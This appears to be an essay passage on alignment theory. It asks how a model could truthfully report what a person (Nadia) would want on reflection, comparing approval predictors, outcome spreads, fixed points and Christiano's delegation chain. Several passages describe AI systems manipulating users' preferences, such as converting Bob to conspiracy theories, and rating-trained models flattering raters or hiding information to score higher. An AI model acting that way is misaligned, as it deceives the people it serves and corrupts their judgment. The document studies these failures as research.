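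The procedure is hard to choose. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) discusses several ways in which economists and philosophers adjust people's preferences, such as correcting for bias, requiring full information, or ignoring choices made under the influence of addiction. Each requires a judgment about what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and a ranking of options doesn't contain that judgment. After the doctor's call, Nadia may feel guilty about leaving. Two designers who knew everything about her could still disagree about whether to treat the guilt as a distortion and wait for it to pass, or as a sign that she has finally understood what leaving means.

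Reporting the spread of outcomes avoids relying on a single month. The model would report to Nadia that 18 of the 24 orders lead her to go and six lead her to stay, so the matter isn't settled. If she asked about the recruiter's offer to ring her father, it would report that all 24 orders lead her to refuse. An approval predictor would probably give neither report to a rater who likes a cheerful yes.

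The spread still depends on choices that the facts about Nadia don't determine, such as how much weight each order gets and whether a split of 23 to 1 counts as settled. A reporter could also answer "not settled" just to avoid mistakes, so training would have to penalise that answer in cases like the furious letter, where every sensible procedure gives the same result.

Another problem is that Nadia may take 18 to 6 as advice. The figures describe months in which she hears no report, but once she hears the figures, she may decide to join the majority.

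### With the report and without it

The fixed-point definition is the only one that guarantees the report will describe Nadia as she is at the end of the month, after hearing it. But the contrarian may have no fixed point, and the Nadia who exaggerates has several, one of which may be the rater's favourite answer. If a designer tells the model which fixed point to prefer, the designer is also deciding what Nadia will want.

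Alternatively, the model could report what she would have wanted if it had told her nothing. Even the contrarian can hear "without this advice, you would have stayed", decide to go, and still agree that the report was true.

The drawback is that the month without advice may be a poor guide, for instance if Nadia's brother had arranged for the doctor to ring first. Christiano and colleagues reject this kind of standard for a similar reason. They would give extra weight to a situation if it resembled the conditions people are adapted to, but not merely because it would have happened by default, since the default may include someone else's manipulation. And if nothing about Nadia's circumstances favours one order, we again have to report a spread of answers.

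### The cost of each evaluating self

A report to Nadia is also an action that can change her, so we can ask which Nadia should judge whether it was a good one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this question for AI systems in general. They use *θ* for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* comes with its own reward function *R*_θ, which scores what the AI does, and the AI's actions can change *θ*. In the simplest cases, the total score over *H* steps is

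*U* = Σ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), for *t* from 0 to *H* − 1,

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t* and *a*ₜ is the AI's action. The formula is incomplete until someone says which *θ* does the scoring at each step. That doesn't matter if some way of behaving is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. If there is none, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

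In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing +100. If Bob scores each step by his views at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that looks more than two steps ahead will therefore always convert him.

Letting the original person do all the scoring can also go badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is. Likewise, an AI that serves only Nadia's excitement today could keep her abroad through her first winter, even if she is unhappy there.

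Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices. The middle column applies them to Nadia.

| Who does the scoring | In Nadia's case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each moment's self | Nadia, day by day | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| The final self | Nadia in ten years | Any influence is fine if she ends up approving |
| The initial self | Nadia today | Holds her to today's wish, even if it makes her miserable |
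| The selves she would have had without the AI | Nadia if she is never told | Gives up on the AI helping her to think better |
| Each moment's self, with no influence allowed | Nadia, developing just as she would have alone | May leave the AI with nothing useful to do |
| Each moment's self, with an AI that looks one step ahead | Nadia as she reads the answer | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows influence that pays off at once |
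| One self that the designer considers correct | Nadia after a named month | Somebody has to choose the self |
| Every self she could become, each of whom must prefer the AI's behaviour to inaction | Nadia after each of the 24 orders | Often only inaction qualifies |

They group Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition with choosing one correct self. They compare ordinary training on human ratings to letting the final self score, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. A model can then get higher ratings by winning raters over, for instance by flattering them or hiding information.

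None of the eight definitions works in every case. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues assumed throughout that the AI knows every reward function and how each one changes, so even a perfect predictor of Nadia would face the same choice.

They also point out that the mathematics may not show which choice is right. Bob's scores could equally describe a man who dreads exercise but loves it once someone talks him into it. Most of us would side with the later self in that story and with the earlier self in the story about conspiracy theories, even though the scores are identical.

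### Leaving the verdict to her

The last option is for the model to report facts and give no verdict. It could tell Nadia that she has misread the shift pattern, or that each time she was away from home before, she wrote about little except coming back. Both facts are true whether or not she hears them, and a rater who likes enthusiasm may dislike both. The drawback is that this doesn't answer her question.

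It isn't perfectly neutral either, because the model has to choose which fact to present first, and if it starts with how much help her father will need, she stays. Letting her decide what to ask about, and when, would at least take that choice away from the model.

Christiano and colleagues describe a much larger version of this idea, which they call indirect normativity. It works through a chain of delegation, using answers to narrow factual questions to guide a powerful AI without asking the AI what is good.

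1. Today's Nadia asks the AI about versions of herself that might exist tomorrow. Has this one eaten? Is she safe? In the example Christiano and colleagues give, one future self has missed a meal and the other hasn't.
2. From all the possible futures that the AI is considering, she picks the person she would most like to hand her judgment to. This is usually herself a day older, but she can pick someone else if she is about to die or thinks that person would decide more wisely. Call this delegate *H*₁.
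3. *H*₁ picks *H*₂ in the same way. Since *H*₁ doesn't exist yet, the AI has to predict what she would say.
4. The process repeats many times. If it goes well, the delegates gradually become wise enough to judge matters that today's Nadia can't understand.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like most.

The delegate who evaluates a possible future need not be one of the people living in it. If the delegate had to be one of them, an AI could easily score well by making those people easy to please.

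Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources and keeps options open for them. People must accept that AI systems will mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and do only the basics meanwhile. The AI must be able to do basic reasoning about what people want and what they will say. And the people in the chain must themselves be reasonable. (They present the scheme as a sketch, and leave open how to combine delegates' views when the future is uncertain.)

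Small errors can build up along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each daily choice has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that no later delegate corrects. The chance of avoiding any such mistake is about 74 per cent over a month (0.99³⁰) and under 3 per cent over a year. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk because in ordinary life, too, people's choices today help to determine who makes their choices tomorrow. This is a fair reply to the objection that the chain is worse than living without AI, but it doesn't show that either leads to a good outcome.

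The chain still relies on predicted verdicts, because from the third step on the AI predicts what each delegate would say. But the chain breaks one hard prediction into many easier ones, mostly about who is fed, safe and free to think. Christiano and colleagues think an AI can do well by knowing that distant delegates will want to be alive and to have options, and they don't expect it to foresee those delegates' opinions in any detail.

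But the easy judgments leave out what matters for Nadia's question. Tonight she could compare a tomorrow in which she talks to the doctor with one in which she talks to the accountant. She is fed and rested in both and may not mind which she gets, but they lead to different decisions about the job. The chain changes who chooses the route, since Nadia chooses it herself one day at a time instead of a designer choosing the whole month for her.

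This fits Christiano's comments in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, where he says that the kind of solution ARC is working on "isn't a substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect" and what they value. He thinks people should decide when and how AI takes part in that process, without being forced by the pressure to stay competitive. He adds that every proposal he has seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation seemed really bad to him.

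The comment he was answering points out that some people want to hurt others to get ahead and would resist any attempt to change that. His reply doesn't resolve this difficulty, because an AI that leaves the final judgment to them leaves those wishes in place. Nadia's case is much milder, but a model that gives her only facts also won't intervene if she understands them all and still decides badly.

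### Six definitions compared

| Definition | What Nadia might hear | Does an answer exist? | Is it single? | Independent of the report? | Can it differ from approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal variable | "You dread leaving" | For present feelings, but probably not for a verdict | Only if we restrict the dictionary | Yes, when the model reads it | Not reliably, if raters' labels fix the dictionary |
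| Named procedure | "After a month that starts with the doctor, you would stay" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the month leaves the report out | Yes |
| Spread of outcomes | "Eighteen orders lead you to go and six to stay" | Yes | Yes, for a fixed set of procedures and weights | Yes, for months without the report | Yes |
| Fixed point | "You will want to go" | Not for the contrarian | Not if she exaggerates | No | Not if the approved answer is a fixed point |
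| Never told | "Without this advice, you would have stayed" | Yes, though it may be a spread | Only if her circumstances settle the order | Yes | Yes |
| Facts only | "You have misread the shift pattern" | Yes for the fact, but there is no verdict | Yes | Yes for the fact, though it may change her mind | Yes |

The named procedure does best on these tests, but they don't check whether anyone had a good reason to choose it. If the procedure were a month in which the recruiter keeps Nadia awake until she agrees, it would pass just as easily.

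Most of the other definitions also leave a value choice to the designer. For the spread, the designer chooses which procedures to include and how much each one counts. For the fixed point, the designer chooses which one to report when there are several. The "never told" definition treats whatever would have happened anyway as the standard, so it is less neutral than it looks. Reading off an internal variable seems purely technical when the variable is a present feeling like dread, but to read off the network's verdict "on reflection", the designer has to specify which reflection would show that the variable is the right one. The designer has the least influence when the model gives only facts, and exercises it mainly by selecting and ordering them.

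A direct translator for wishes can be well-defined, but its definition must include a reflection procedure *R*. The translator's answer about the diamond depends on the question and the predictor's internal state *z*, while its answer about a wish also depends on *R*. Without *R*, the definition is incomplete, much as "is the pharmacy on the left?" is incomplete until we know which way someone is facing. With *R* stated, there are right and wrong answers. The right answer may be available in the model, and an approval predictor may still give the wrong one.

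Nadia's question didn't mention *R*, however. As she asked it, the question has a direct translator only where every reasonable procedure gives the same answer, as with the recruiter's call to her father. When the question is about the job, a truthful reporter has to include the procedure in its answer. "After a month that starts with the doctor, you would decide to stay" can be true. If the model shortens this to "you would want to stay", it presents the designer's choice of month as a fact about Nadia.
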